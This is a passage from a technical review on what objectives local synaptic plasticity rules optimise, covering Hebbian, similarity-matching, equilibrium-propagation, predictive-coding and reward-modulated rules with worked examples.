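The unselective state (1, 1) is a saddle. Changing the outputs to (1.1, 0.9) raises J from 0.083 to 0.088, so learning magnifies any small imbalance until the neuron responds to only one input. Intrator and Cooper prove that for any number of linearly independent inputs, the only stable states are those in which the neuron responds to exactly one of them.

The starting weights, rather than the objective, determine which input the neuron comes to respond to. A neuron that responds only to an input with probability p has an objective value of J = 1/(12p²). Responding to an input that appears a quarter of the time therefore scores 1.33, four times as much as responding to one that appears half the time, but both states are stable.

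The derivation also assumes that the threshold always equals the current average, but in a real cell it would lag. With a constant input of 1, the output settles at 1 if the threshold keeps up. Linearising around that point shows that the output spirals towards it when the threshold adjusts between one and about six times as fast as the weight, and spirals away when the threshold is slower than the weight. A spiral rules out a smooth gradient for the weight and threshold together, so J describes the rule only when the threshold is fast.

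### Nonlinear Hebbian learning

Many rules have the form

Δw = ηx f(wᵀx)

in which the change is proportional to the input and depends in some nonlinear way on the weighted sum of all the inputs. Such a rule always passes the symmetry test. The derivative of the update to weight i with respect to weight j is the average of xᵢxⱼf′(wᵀx), which is the same with i and j exchanged. The objective is the average of F(wᵀx), where F is the integral of f. Usually the weights also need a limit on their length.

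Brito and Gerstner show that many models fit this form. The function f combines the neuron's response curve with the dependence of plasticity on its output, and only the combination matters for learning. A linear neuron with nonlinear plasticity can therefore learn exactly what a nonlinear neuron with linear plasticity learns. Independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into independent sources, is usually the first kind of model, and sparse coding, which reconstructs an input from a few active neurons, is the second. For a single neuron, sparse coding reduces to Oja's rule with a nonlinear response, and the sparsity penalty affects learning only by shaping that response. The BCM rule also fits, with an f that shifts as the threshold moves.

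These models were meant to explain receptive fields, the patterns of input that best drive a neuron. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. Brito and Gerstner whitened small patches of natural images, which removes correlations between pairs of pixels and gives every direction the same variance. They calculated the average of F for several candidate receptive fields, using five nonlinearities from existing models. A localised, oriented edge scored highest under all five.

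They also ran the learning rules themselves with ten functions. Seven produced oriented edges, and reversing the sign of any of those seven produced patterns that looked random. The other three, which were linear or symmetric, didn't produce oriented edges with either sign. Linear functions fail because Hebb's and Oja's rules depend only on variance, which whitening makes equal in every direction.

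The explanation lies mostly in the images. An edge detector's output on natural images has high kurtosis, meaning it is usually near zero but occasionally very large, and a wide class of functions F reward this. The choice of function still matters somewhat, because each model needs the right sign and parameters in a suitable range. But within that range, Brito and Gerstner found similar agreement for speech sounds and for simulated input to the next visual area. In networks of competing neurons, the number of neurons and the preprocessing of the images affected the variety of receptive fields more than the nonlinearity did.

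Many different objectives produce oriented edges, which weakens a common argument in neuroscience. In that argument, a theorist assumes that the brain maximises sparseness, for example, derives a learning rule from that assumption, obtains oriented edges and counts their match with real cells as support for sparseness. Brito and Gerstner conclude that oriented receptive fields can't distinguish between models based on these objectives, and their simulations support this. The match does help to rule out objectives that depend only on variance, at least for whitened inputs.

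*Tensor decomposition of higher-order correlations by nonlinear Hebbian plasticity* (Ocker and Buice, 2021) studies a linear neuron whose Hebbian term is yᵃx and whose weight vector stays at length 1. With a = 1 this is Oja's rule. With a = 2 the update depends on averages of products of three inputs, xᵢxⱼxₖ. These averages form a cube of numbers (a tensor), whereas pairwise correlations form a square (a matrix). The objective is the average of yᵃ⁺¹ at fixed weight length, and learning stops at the tensor's eigenvectors, the analogues of a matrix's eigenvectors.

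Oja's rule can converge to only one weight vector, apart from its sign, but these rules can converge to several. Ocker and Buice prove this for tensors with orthogonal components. When a = 2, a component's growth rate is proportional to its strength multiplied by its current overlap with the weights, so a weaker component can win if the weights start closer to it. For example, if two components have strengths 3 and 1, and the weights overlap with them by 0.2 and 0.8, the growth rates are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8 and the weaker component wins. In simulations on whitened image patches, the weights usually converged to the strongest component, whose share of the possible starting points was about three times that of the next. Finding the strongest component of a general tensor is NP-hard, so it would be surprising if a simple local rule always found it.

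All of this requires the update to be linear in the presynaptic activity. If the Hebbian term is yx² instead, where each synapse squares its own input, the cross-derivatives are the averages of xᵢ²xⱼ and xⱼ²xᵢ. These generally differ, so the Hebbian part is no longer an ordinary gradient. Ocker and Buice show that learning can still settle only at eigenvectors of the corresponding correlations, so one can predict its possible endpoints without having an objective.

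### A rule from Fisher information

Echeveste and Gros (2014), in *Generating functionals for computational intelligence*, started from a very different principle, that a neuron's output distribution should stop changing once the neuron has learned the statistics of its inputs. Small further changes in the weights should then have little effect on the distribution. They therefore minimise the distribution's sensitivity to a proportional change in all the weights, as measured by its Fisher information.

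Echeveste (2016) argues in *Complementary approaches to Synaptic Plasticity* that a neuron should keep Fisher information low because it doesn't need to estimate its own weights, and high sensitivity to them would make its output vulnerable to noise in them. Statisticians, by contrast, usually want Fisher information to be high so that they can estimate a parameter accurately.

The exact calculation would make each synapse's change depend on the details of all the others. To get a local rule, Echeveste and Gros treat each input separately, an approximation that is exact only for a neuron with one synapse. They also replace the number of synapses with 2 in the resulting formula, which changes the results only slightly. The quantity to minimise becomes

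E[(2 + u(1 − 2y))²]

Here u is the weighted sum of the inputs, each minus its average, and y is the firing rate, an S-shaped function of u that runs from 0 to 1. The resulting rule is Hebbian for moderate u and changes sign when u is too far from zero, beyond about ±2.4 in the simplest case. The weights therefore stop growing without a decay term or a fixed length for the weight vector.

In a simulation with 100 inputs, one of which had twice the standard deviation of the others, the weight on that input rose to about 9.1. The other weights scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23. The rule had extracted the first principal component, as Oja's rule does, although variance does not appear in its derivation.

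The two rules behave differently when the input variances are equal. Echeveste and Gros gave the neuron two main input directions with equal variance but differently shaped distributions, and ran the simulation 1,000 times from random starting weights. They did the same with a version of Oja's rule adapted to this kind of neuron.

| Competing directions | Fisher-information rule | Adapted Oja's rule |
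|---|---|---|
| Two-peaked against double exponential | 88.8% | 97.0% |
| Gaussian against double exponential | 65.4% | 99.8% |
| Two-peaked against Gaussian | 64.0% | 42.1% |

Each figure is the share of runs in which the weights aligned with the direction named first, which always has the lower kurtosis. The Fisher-information rule favours low kurtosis in every pairing, while Oja's rule shows no such consistent preference. Inputs like these test competing objectives better than inputs with one dominant direction, where both rules produce the same result.

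Fisher information probably accounts for little of this. Echeveste shows that a simple cubic rule behaves in much the same way, and that the behaviour depends on the general shape of the curve, which is Hebbian in the middle and reversed at the extremes. When the response curve is fixed, the Fisher-derived rule is also a nonlinear Hebbian rule, with F(u) = −½(2 + u(1 − 2y))². It favours low kurtosis, the opposite of sparse coding. By Brito and Gerstner's analysis, it should learn random-looking patterns from whitened natural images, which would count against it as a model of the visual cortex.

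### Spike timing

The rules discussed so far depend on firing rates, but synapses also respond to the timing of individual impulses, or spikes. In the triplet model, which modellers have fitted to data from visual cortex, a postsynaptic spike strengthens the synapse if both neurons fired shortly before it. A presynaptic spike weakens the synapse if the postsynaptic neuron fired shortly before.

To derive an objective, Brito and Gerstner assume that both neurons fire at random, as independent Poisson processes with given rates. The precise timing then averages out, and the expected change is proportional to x(y² − by), where x and y are now the two firing rates and b is a constant, about 22 spikes per second in their fit. They also approximate the neuron's response as zero below a threshold input and a straight line above it. The rule is then a nonlinear Hebbian rule that climbs the average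 of

⅓y³ − ½by²

up to a constant factor. This closely resembles the BCM objective, with b in place of the moving threshold. Because b is fixed, nothing stops the weights from growing, and the neuron needs some other mechanism to limit them.

The assumption that input and output spikes are independent is weak, because an input spike makes an output spike more likely just afterwards. Echeveste built a different model of spike timing, based on two decaying chemical signals at the synapse, and compared it with data from two kinds of neuron. When spikes were random and independent, the settings that fit hippocampal neurons gave a BCM-like curve. With the settings that fit neurons from the upper layers of the cortex, weakening dominated, and strengthening returned only when the two neurons' spikes were correlated. An objective derived from firing rates alone would therefore leave out the correlations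 that allow these cortical synapses to strengthen.

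## What do networks of neurons with local rules optimise together?

If several linear neurons receive the same inputs and each follows Oja's rule, they all learn the first principal component, so the extra neurons are redundant. To represent more of the input, the neurons have to influence one another. In 1990 Földiák proposed a network that does this with two local rules. The feedforward connections, which run from the inputs to the neurons, follow a Hebbian rule, while the lateral connections between neurons follow an anti-Hebbian rule, so neurons that are active together come to inhibit each other.

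For a long time theorists postulated local learning rules without deriving them from an objective, and the rules they did derive for single-layer networks were nonlocal. *Why do similarity matching objectives lead to Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks?* (Pehlevan, Sengupta and Chklovskii, 2017) explains why one particular objective, similarity matching, does give local rules.

### Similarity matching

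The idea is that similar inputs should produce similar outputs. If the dot product measures similarity, the objective is to minimise the average of

(xₛ·xₜ − yₛ·yₜ)²

over all pairs of inputs xₛ and xₜ, where yₛ and yₜ are the network's outputs for them. A network with fewer neurons than inputs can't match every similarity. The best it can do is keep the directions in which the inputs vary most, one for each neuron, which together form the principal subspace. Rotating all the outputs together leaves their dot products unchanged, so a single neuron needn't correspond to a single principal component.

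This objective doesn't mention weights, and it compares each input with every other input, which no synapse could do. Pehlevan and colleagues remove both obstacles with a change of variables. Multiplying out the square and dropping the part that depends only on the inputs leaves

−2 Σ cᵢⱼ² + Σ dᵢₖ²

Here cᵢⱼ is the average product of output i and input j, and dᵢₖ is the average product of outputs i and k. Any square can be rewritten as the solution of a small optimisation problem:

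−c² = minimum over W of (W² − 2Wc)
d² = maximum over M of (2Md − M²)

The minimum is at W = c and the maximum at M = d. Introducing one W for each c and one M for each d turns the objective into

Σ (2Wᵢⱼ² − 4Wᵢⱼcᵢⱼ) + Σ (2Mᵢₖdᵢₖ − Mᵢₖ²)

which the network has to minimise over W and the outputs and maximise over M. The averages c and d now appear unsquared, so the network can handle one input at a time. Each W and each M also has its own term, which involves only the activity of the two neurons it connects.

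Pehlevan and colleagues show that the outputs can settle first, with the weights held fixed. Their activity changes at the rate Wx − My until y = M⁻¹Wx, so W contains the feedforward weights and M the strengths of lateral inhibition. Then W takes a step down its slope and M a step up:

ΔWᵢⱼ = 2η(yᵢxⱼ − Wᵢⱼ)
ΔMᵢₖ = (η/τ)(yᵢyₖ − Mᵢₖ)

A larger τ makes the lateral weights learn more slowly. Both rules have a Hebbian form, but the lateral rule has an anti-Hebbian effect because M appears with a minus sign in the equation for the activity.

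A small change to the lateral rule changes the objective. If the decay term Mᵢₖ is replaced with 1 when i = k and 0 otherwise, the network still finds the principal subspace but also whitens its outputs.

### A game with one payoff

Once the outputs have settled, the objective depends only on the feedforward weights W and the lateral weights M. It is like the payoff in a two-player game, where changes in W lower it and changes in M raise it. The feedforward weights lower it by aligning with the directions of greatest variance. If they all align with the same direction, the lateral weights can raise the objective again, which keeps the neurons from all learning that direction.

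The smallest case has one neuron and one input, which stays at 1. The payoff is

S(w, m) = 2w² − m² − 2w²/m

and learning should end at m = 1 and w = 1 or −1, where the payoff is −1. If the weights start at w = 1 and m = 2, the payoff is −3 and has to rise. If they start at w = 8 and m = 4, it is 80 and has to fall. The payoff is therefore not a Lyapunov function for the network, and its value doesn't reveal how far learning has progressed.

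The two weights don't follow the gradient of any other function either. Their rates of change are

w′ = 2w/m − 2w
m′ = (w²/m² − m)/τ

At w = m = 1, the cross-derivatives are −2 and 2/τ. These have opposite signs for every τ, so the rule fails the symmetry test, as do the mixed networks of Ninou and colleagues. When τ is above 9/16, the weights spiral into the solution, so no smooth metric can turn the rule into a gradient flow.

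The rule can still have an objective in the weaker, Lyapunov sense. In this example the original similarity error is (1 − y²)², with y = w/m. At w = m = 2 the output is already perfect, but if τ = 1 it starts to fall, so the error rises before it returns to zero. If τ = ½, however, several terms cancel and leave

y′ = (2/m) y(1 − y²)

The output then moves steadily towards 1 or −1, and the error never rises. The same cancellation occurs with any number of neurons, as long as the steps are small and each uses the average over the whole dataset. The similarity error is therefore a Lyapunov function for the whole network at this ratio of learning rates.

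The network also has an objective when the lateral weights learn much faster than the feedforward ones. The lateral weights then stay close to their best values, and the feedforward weights alone follow the gradient of that objective, which is 2w² − 3w⁴ᐟ³ in the example. Similarly, the BCM rule's objective described learning only when the threshold adjusted quickly.

### Does the network find the solution?

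For larger networks, Pehlevan and colleagues derive how slowly the lateral weights can learn before the solution becomes unstable. If σᵢ and σⱼ are the variances of the inputs along any two directions in the principal subspace, their condition simplifies to

τ < (σᵢ² + σⱼ²) / 2(σᵢ − σⱼ)²

The network had to reduce ten-dimensional test data to three dimensions. The three largest variances were 3, 2 and 1, so the pair 3 and 1 sets the stability limit at τ = 1.25. Above this limit, the simulated weights oscillated indefinitely at a roughly constant distance from the solution. Any τ up to ½ is stable for all data.

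They also compared their network, with τ = ½, to two older networks that use heuristic rules, Oja's Subspace Network and Sanger's Generalized Hebbian Algorithm. Averaged over ten trials, the derived rules converged much faster. This is limited evidence that deriving rules from an objective improves them, because the comparison used one artificial dataset and the derived feedforward rule includes an extra factor of 2, even though all the networks had the same nominal learning rate.

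Centorrino, Bullo and Russo (2025), in *Similarity Matching Networks*, came closer to a full proof of convergence by separating three time scales. Activity settles fastest, then the lateral weights, then the feedforward weights. They prove that each of the first two stages has a single best value, which the network approaches exponentially fast. The third stage has many equally good solutions, and they prove that, if two conjectures hold, the feedforward weights reach one of them from almost every starting point. One conjecture is that the feedforward weights of different neurons never become linearly dependent if they start out independent. The other is that learning has no other stable stopping points. Their network converged in all 500 simulations, even in three where they deliberately violated the independence assumption. The algorithm of Pehlevan and colleagues failed in those three.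 The proof assumes that all the data are available at once, whereas an animal's brain gets its inputs one after another.

The approach extends to deeper networks. *Structured and Deep Similarity Matching via Structured and Deep Hebbian Networks* (Obeid, Ramambason and Pehlevan, 2019) derives local rules for several layers with feedback between them, and again the objective splits into one term per synapse. Matching a nonlinear measure of similarity is harder. *Kernel Similarity Matching with Hebbian Neural Networks* (Luther and Seung, 2022) derives local rules for this, but they minimise only an upper bound on the mismatch. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, the network did well with up to 16 neurons, but adding more made the match worse. Here too, learning converged only if the lateral weights learned fast enough.

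### Contrastive Hebbian learning

Similarity matching doesn't require target outputs. When a network has to perform a task, adjusting the synapses deep inside it requires information about how they affect the error at the output. Backpropagation computes this information using distant weights, while energy-based methods obtain it by letting the network's activity settle twice under different conditions.

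The activity of such a network moves towards a minimum of an energy function E. In a Hopfield network, a classic example, the energy contains a term −wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ for every connection, where sᵢ and sⱼ are the activities of the two neurons. In contrastive Hebbian learning, the network first settles with only its input fixed (the free phase). It then settles again with its output held at the correct answer (the clamped phase). Each weight changes in proportion to

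(sᵢsⱼ in the clamped phase) − (sᵢsⱼ in the free phase)

which is Hebbian in the clamped phase and anti-Hebbian in the free phase.

This rule performs exact gradient descent on an objective, the clamped energy minus the free energy, because at a minimum of the energy, a small shift in activity has no first-order effect on E, so the slope of the minimum energy with respect to wᵢⱼ is −sᵢsⱼ. Scellier, Ernoult and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Learning Algorithms for Analog Computing*, credit the proof to Movellan (1991), but note that it isn't clear whether this difference makes a good objective.

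Learning can reduce the difference between a network's clamped and free energies without reducing its error. For example, suppose a single neuron has energy ½k(s − w)², where s is its activity and k measures how strongly it resists being moved. When free, the neuron settles at s = w and its energy is zero. When clamped to the correct answer t, its energy is ½k(t − w)². If k is fixed, the difference is proportional to the squared error. But if learning can also change k, it can lower the objective by reducing k while the output stays just as wrong.

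In 2003 Xie and Seung found a condition under which contrastive Hebbian learning approximates backpropagation in a layered network. According to *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022), the feedback from higher to lower layers must shrink geometrically from layer to layer. Clamping the output then disturbs the lower layers only slightly, and the two methods' updates agree to first order.

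### Equilibrium propagation

Scellier and Bengio's *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016) replaces the clamp with a gentle push. The designer chooses any cost C that measures output error. After the free phase, the network settles again under the energy E + βC, where β is the nudging strength. The weight change is the difference between the two phases divided by β. As β approaches zero, this change becomes the negative gradient of the cost.

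In practice β isn't zero, and Scellier and colleagues show what the rule follows then. It does exact gradient descent on a different function:

L = [min(E + βC) − min E] / β

For positive β, L is a lower bound on the task cost. The free state is also available in the nudged phase, where its energy is min E plus β times the task cost, so the nudged minimum can't be higher than that. Subtracting min E and dividing by β gives the bound. For negative β, which pushes the output away from the correct answer, dividing by β reverses the inequality, so L is an upper bound.

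With E = ½(s − w)² and C = ½(s − t)², the nudged activity is (w + βt)/(1 + β), and

L = ½(w − t)² / (1 + β)

L is the task cost divided by 1 + β. If the task cost is 2, then L is 1.82 for β = 0.1 and 2.22 for β = −0.1. A centred version of the rule compares a positive nudge with a negative one, so it descends the average of the two functions, which is 2.02 in this example. The error of the one-sided versions is proportional to β, and that of the centred version is proportional to β².

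In this example the finite nudge affects only the speed of learning, because all these functions have their minimum at w = t. The nudge can matter more when other parameters also learn. If the energy is again ½k(s − w)² and k is learned too, L is the task cost times k/(k + β). Learning can then lower L under a positive nudge by reducing k, which loosens the bound without changing the output, whereas under a negative nudge it has to raise k to lower L this way, which tightens the bound.

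The bounds may explain a striking experimental result. Scellier and colleagues trained the same kind of convolutional Hopfield network with seven rules on five sets of images. These are some of the test errors, in per cent:

| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Hebbian learning | 0.61 | 31.4 | 71.4 |
| Equilibrium propagation, positive nudge | 1.66 | 72.6 | 89.4 |
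| Equilibrium propagation, negative nudge | 0.42 | 11.9 | 44.7 |
| Equilibrium propagation, centred | 0.44 | 11.1 | 37.0 |
| Coupled learning, centred | 0.44 | 14.9 | 46.5 |
| Truncated backpropagation | 0.42 | 10.1 | 33.4 |

All the rules did reasonably well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but they differed greatly on the harder CIFAR sets of colour photographs. The direction of the bound is a more plausible explanation for the failure of positive nudges than the usual one, which was that their error is proportional to β. Negative nudges have an error of the same order and did far better. But on a fourth dataset, of house numbers, negative nudges failed with the same starting weights, while the centred rule reached 3.5%.

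Coupled learning moves the output part of the way to the correct answer and holds it there. Scellier and colleagues show that it descends none of the objectives its inventors and others had proposed for it. It still beat contrastive Hebbian learning, which does have an exact objective, by a wide margin on both CIFAR datasets. An exact objective evidently matters less than one close to the task loss, and a rule can work fairly well without any known objective.

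Real networks are noisy and don't settle into a single state. Litman (2025), in *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles*, treats the activity as random, with lower-energy states more likely. The free energy, which combines the average energy with the spread of the states, then replaces the minimum energy. Litman proves that the average two-phase update is the exact gradient of the difference in free energy between the phases, however strong the nudge. This difference equals the average task cost as the nudge rises gradually from zero to full strength, so it too underestimates the cost without a nudge.

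All these results require the network to have an energy function, so any two neurons must influence each other equally. This is the symmetry test again, applied to activity instead of weights. In a Hopfield network, connection strengths must be equal in both directions, which they generally aren't in real neurons. *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (2026) extends the method to networks without an energy function.

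### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of perception in which each layer of the brain predicts the activity of another and passes on only the errors. As a learning rule for a layered network, it uses the energy

F = ½ Σ |zₗ − Wₗzₗ₋₁|²

where zₗ is the activity of layer l, and Wₗzₗ₋₁ is the prediction from the layer below. With the input and the correct output both fixed, the hidden layers settle until F is as low as possible. Each weight then changes in proportion to the prediction error on one side of the connection and the activity on the other. This is local if separate neurons represent the errors, although the feedback that moves the hidden layers still relies on the same weights as the forward predictions.

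The weights descend the energy that remains after the activity has settled. For deep linear networks, Innocenti, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?*, calculate this energy exactly. It is the squared error between the correct output and the network's ordinary output, rescaled by a matrix that depends on the weights. With one hidden neuron it is

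½(y − w₂w₁x)² / (1 + w₂²)

The rescaling has a large effect near saddles, points where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Suppose the network has two hidden neurons in a chain, with x = y = 1. Near the point where all three weights are zero, the ordinary loss is about ½ − w₁w₂w₃, which is almost flat. The settled energy is about ½ − w₁w₂w₃ − ½w₃², which curves downwards along w₃. When all the weights are 0.1, the slope along w₃ is about 0.01 for the loss and 0.11 for the energy.

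Innocenti and colleagues prove that, in linear networks of any depth, the energy curves downwards in some direction at the origin and at a wider class of saddles where the weights multiply to zero. They call such saddles strict. The ordinary loss has no downward curvature at many of these points, so gradient descent can get stuck there. They conjecture that every saddle of the energy is strict. In their experiments, which included nonlinear networks, predictive coding escaped from starting points near the origin much faster than backpropagation with the same learning rate.

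This doesn't make predictive coding better overall. The proofs assume the activity has fully settled, which takes more iterations in deeper networks, and Innocenti and colleagues note that engineers already have other ways to deal with the saddle at the origin. The energy can also fall when the task loss doesn't. If w₁ and w₂ are both zero in the three-weight example, the output is zero whatever w₃ is, yet the energy still falls as w₃ grows.

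The same thing can happen at the end of training if the network can't fit all its examples. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron is trained on two examples that both have the input 1, but have the answers 0 and 2. The best output is 1. Weights of w₁ = w₂ = 1 give this output with an energy of 0.25, while w₁ = ⅓ and w₂ = 3 give it with an energy of 0.05. The energy keeps falling towards zero as w₂ grows and w₁ shrinks, so it has no minimum unless something such as weight decay limits the weights.

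### When the rules match backpropagation

Millidge and colleagues trace the agreement between these methods and backpropagation to the free phase, in which the network settles into a state where its internal energy has zero slope. When the correct answer is introduced, only the task loss pushes on the activity at first, so the activity starts to move exactly down the loss gradient. As it moves away from the first state, internal forces build up and the match with backpropagation gets worse. The updates therefore approximate backpropagation when the second settled state is close to the first. In small networks, the approximation error usually grew in proportion to the distance between the two states.

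Predictive coding can keep the states close by giving errors in the hidden layer more weight than errors at the output. If hidden-layer errors count 100 times as much, the factor 1 + w₂² in the example becomes 1 + w₂²/100, and the energy is nearly proportional to the task loss. The network can also reproduce backpropagation exactly by updating the weights using the first movement of the activity, before it settles, but it then needs control signals to time the updates.

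| Method | What it descends exactly | Match with the task loss | Condition for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Hebbian learning | Clamped minus free energy | Approximate | Weak feedback and an energy function |
| Equilibrium propagation, one-sided | A lower or upper bound on the task cost | Exact in the limit, with an error proportional to β | Weak nudge, settled activity and an energy function |
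| Equilibrium propagation, centred | The average of the two bounds | Exact in the limit, with an error proportional to β² | The same |
| Predictive coding, settled | The settled energy | Exact in the limit, up to a constant factor | Hidden errors count far more than output errors |
| Predictive coding, first movement | The task loss | Exact | Precisely timed updates |

### How well do these methods scale?

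Until recently, researchers had tested these methods only on fairly small problems. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) combines two of them to train a ten-layer network on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The combined method uses the predictive coding energy but nudges the output, as in centred equilibrium propagation, instead of clamping it. The correct category was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. The best earlier result for equilibrium propagation was 30.0%, on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

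Other researchers have worked on depth and speed. Kerjan and colleagues report that Innocenti, Achour and Buckley trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers by rescaling parts of the energy, though only on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images. Goemaere and coauthors rewrote the settling process in terms of errors instead of activities, which made simulations more than 100 times faster.

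The ImageNet result shows that the approximate gradient is accurate enough for a large task, but not that the brain or an energy-efficient chip could compute it this way. Kerjan and colleagues ran everything on ordinary graphics processors, and they say it remains unclear whether physical hardware could carry out the settling process efficiently. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, lists repeated settling and the need for an energy function as the main drawbacks of equilibrium propagation.

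The experiments also support the claim that nudging makes a network follow the cost its designers chose. On the 32-by-32 images, Kerjan and colleagues trained a five-layer network with each of two costs. With squared error, the top guess was wrong for 70.8% of images under equilibrium propagation and 70.7% under backpropagation. With cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct category a low probability, the figures were 60.0% and 59.8%. Changing the cost shifted the error rate by more than ten percentage points, while changing the learning rule shifted it by at most 0.2.

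## Do reward-driven plasticity rules maximise reward?

Equilibrium propagation and predictive coding need to be given the correct output, but an animal looking for food usually finds out only whether its actions worked. Three-factor rules suit this situation because one reward signal, broadcast to every synapse, turns recent Hebbian changes into lasting ones. Many of these rules don't maximise reward, however. Some settle where every option is equally rewarding, even if another mix of choices would bring more reward. In others, the Hebbian part pulls the network towards an objective unrelated to reward.

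### Two terms in the average update

If e is a synapse's eligibility trace, such as the product of its input and the neuron's output, and S is a success signal that rises with the reward R, the weight change at the end of a trial is

Δw = ηSe

Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2010), in *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, split the average of this change into two terms:

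average Δw = η [Cov(S, e) + S̄ē]

The bars denote averages over trials. The covariance, Cov(S, e), is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means, so it is positive when the trace tends to be larger on successful trials. Only this term depends on how activity and reward vary together. Shuffling the rewards among the trials would leave the other term, S̄ē, unchanged. That term is the Hebbian rule's own change multiplied by the average success signal, and Frémaux and colleagues call it the unsupervised bias. For a linear neuron with the trace xy and a fixed S̄, the bias follows the gradient of S̄ times the objective of plain Hebbian learning, which is half the average squared output.

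The bias can easily be larger than the covariance. Suppose a neuron with a constant input of 1 fires on half the trials, and the trace is 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't. The animal receives a reward of 0.8 when the neuron fires and 1 when it stays silent, so firing less would increase reward. If S is the raw reward, the covariance is −0.05, but the bias is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the synapse strengthens and the neuron fires more.

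Researchers still use rules that multiply Hebbian changes by raw reward. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) does this in the inner loop of an evolutionary algorithm. Neuroscientists usually assume the broadcast signal without deriving it from an objective. By contrast, *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026), a machine learning paper, derives a three-factor rule from a stated loss for tasks with known answers.

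Subtracting the average reward from S removes the bias by making S̄ zero. Measuring the trace relative to its own average also removes the bias. Either change leaves a covariance rule.

### Covariance rules and the matching law

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein formulated the matching law, which holds that animals divide their choices among options in proportion to the rewards they get from each. An animal that gets two thirds of its food from one place goes there about two thirds of the time. Equivalently, every option it chooses yields the same average reward per choice.

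Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, proved that covariance rules generally come to rest at matching. Loewenstein sets out the argument for two options in *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* (2010). Let p be the probability of choosing option 1, and let r₁ and r₂ be the average rewards per choice. The neural activity N affects the reward only through the choice it leads to, so once the choice is known, activity and reward are independent. The covariance then reduces to

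Cov(R, N) = p · d · (r₁ − r₂)

where d is the average amount by which N exceeds its overall mean when the animal chooses option 1. At rest the covariance is zero. If the animal still chooses both options, and its activity differs between them, r₁ must equal r₂. The proof makes no assumption about the wiring of the network.

On the way to this resting point, choices follow the replicator equation, which also appears in evolutionary game theory:

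p′ = ηp(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

The animal shifts towards whichever option currently yields more reward per choice. The network's architecture affects only the learning rate η, which may vary with p.

Whether this maximises reward depends on the task. If each option pays a fixed average amount, the animal ends up always choosing the better one. But suppose option 1 pays 0.9 − 0.8p, so that it pays less the more often the animal uses it, like a berry patch that needs time to regrow, while option 2 always pays 0.3. The difference in pay is 0.6 − 0.8p, which is zero at p = 0.75. There both options pay 0.30, and so the animal earns 0.30 per choice. Its average income at any p is

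p(0.9 − 0.8p) + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p − 0.8p²

which is highest at p = 0.375, where it is 0.4125.

The rule's implied objective is the function whose slope is the difference in pay:

U = 0.6p − 0.4p²

Income is 0.3 + 0.6p − 0.8p², which differs from U only in the constant and the coefficient of p². An animal that starts at p = 0.5 and follows the rule raises U from 0.20 to 0.225, but its income falls from 0.40 to 0.30, so income is not a Lyapunov function for this rule. For constant η, the rule is steepest ascent on U under the Fisher metric for a biased coin, up to a constant factor. With two options such a U always exists, because p is a single number and any smooth function of one variable is the derivative of another. With three or more options, the symmetry test for such a U can fail if the options affect one another's rewards in a circular way.

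### Adding the past back in

The slope of income is 0.6 − 1.6p, but the rule follows 0.6 − 0.8p. It omits the remaining −0.8p, which is the effect of choosing option 1 more often on how much reward that option gives. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, prove that any method that seeks the conditions for maximum reward but ignores the effect of past choices on present reward ends up matching.

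A version of the example with explicit memory shows how to restore the missing part. Let option 1 pay 0.9 minus 0.08 for each time the animal chose it in the last ten trials, and let the choices be independent. The covariance between the reward and the current choice is p(1 − p)(0.6 − 0.8p), as before. Each of the previous ten choices also has a covariance with the current reward, equal to p(1 − p)(−0.08p). All eleven add up to

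p(1 − p)(0.6 − 1.6p)

and the last factor is exactly the slope of income. Loewenstein and Seung proved the general result, that a rule that follows the sum of the covariances between reward and all past activity generally maximises reward.

A synapse could approximate this sum with a longer eligibility trace. *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum* (Seung, 2004) treats matching and maximising as results of one family of algorithms, REINFORCE, with traces of different lengths. In the example, a trace that covers the current choice and the previous five settles at p = 0.5 and earns 0.40, much closer to the maximum. However, longer traces also pick up chance correlations between the reward and choices that did not affect it. Seung therefore suggests that a short trace may be worth using despite its bias, because it lets an animal learn faster and cope better when conditions change.

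Better information can also close the gap between matching and maximising. In one of Sakai and Fukai's tasks, option 1 pays 1 after option 2 but nothing after itself, while option 2 pays 0.2 after option 1 and 0.4 after itself. Matching earns an average of 0.25 per choice. Choosing at random with a fixed probability earns at most 0.45, and alternating earns 0.60. In a harder task, where the reward depended on the current choice and the two before it, they simulated an actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learner that also estimates how much reward to expect in each situation. When it could base its choices on the previous two, it reached the highest possible income. With less information, it earned less than the best strategy that uses the same information. So the same learning principle can lead to matching in one case and maximising in another, depending on what the learner remembers.

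Animals sometimes match even when doing so earns them less reward. Kubanek and Snyder (2015), in *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff*, gave monkeys a task in which they would have earned more by favouring the richer option more strongly than matching requires, but the monkeys still matched almost exactly.

### A covariance rule in the fruit fly

*Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* (Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues, 2023) linked matching to specific synapses. Each fly was alone in a Y-shaped arena with clean air in one arm and a different odour in each of the other two. Reaching the end of a scented arm counted as a choice, and if a reward was due, a pulse of red light activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons. The arena then reset, with clean air in the arm where the fly stood.

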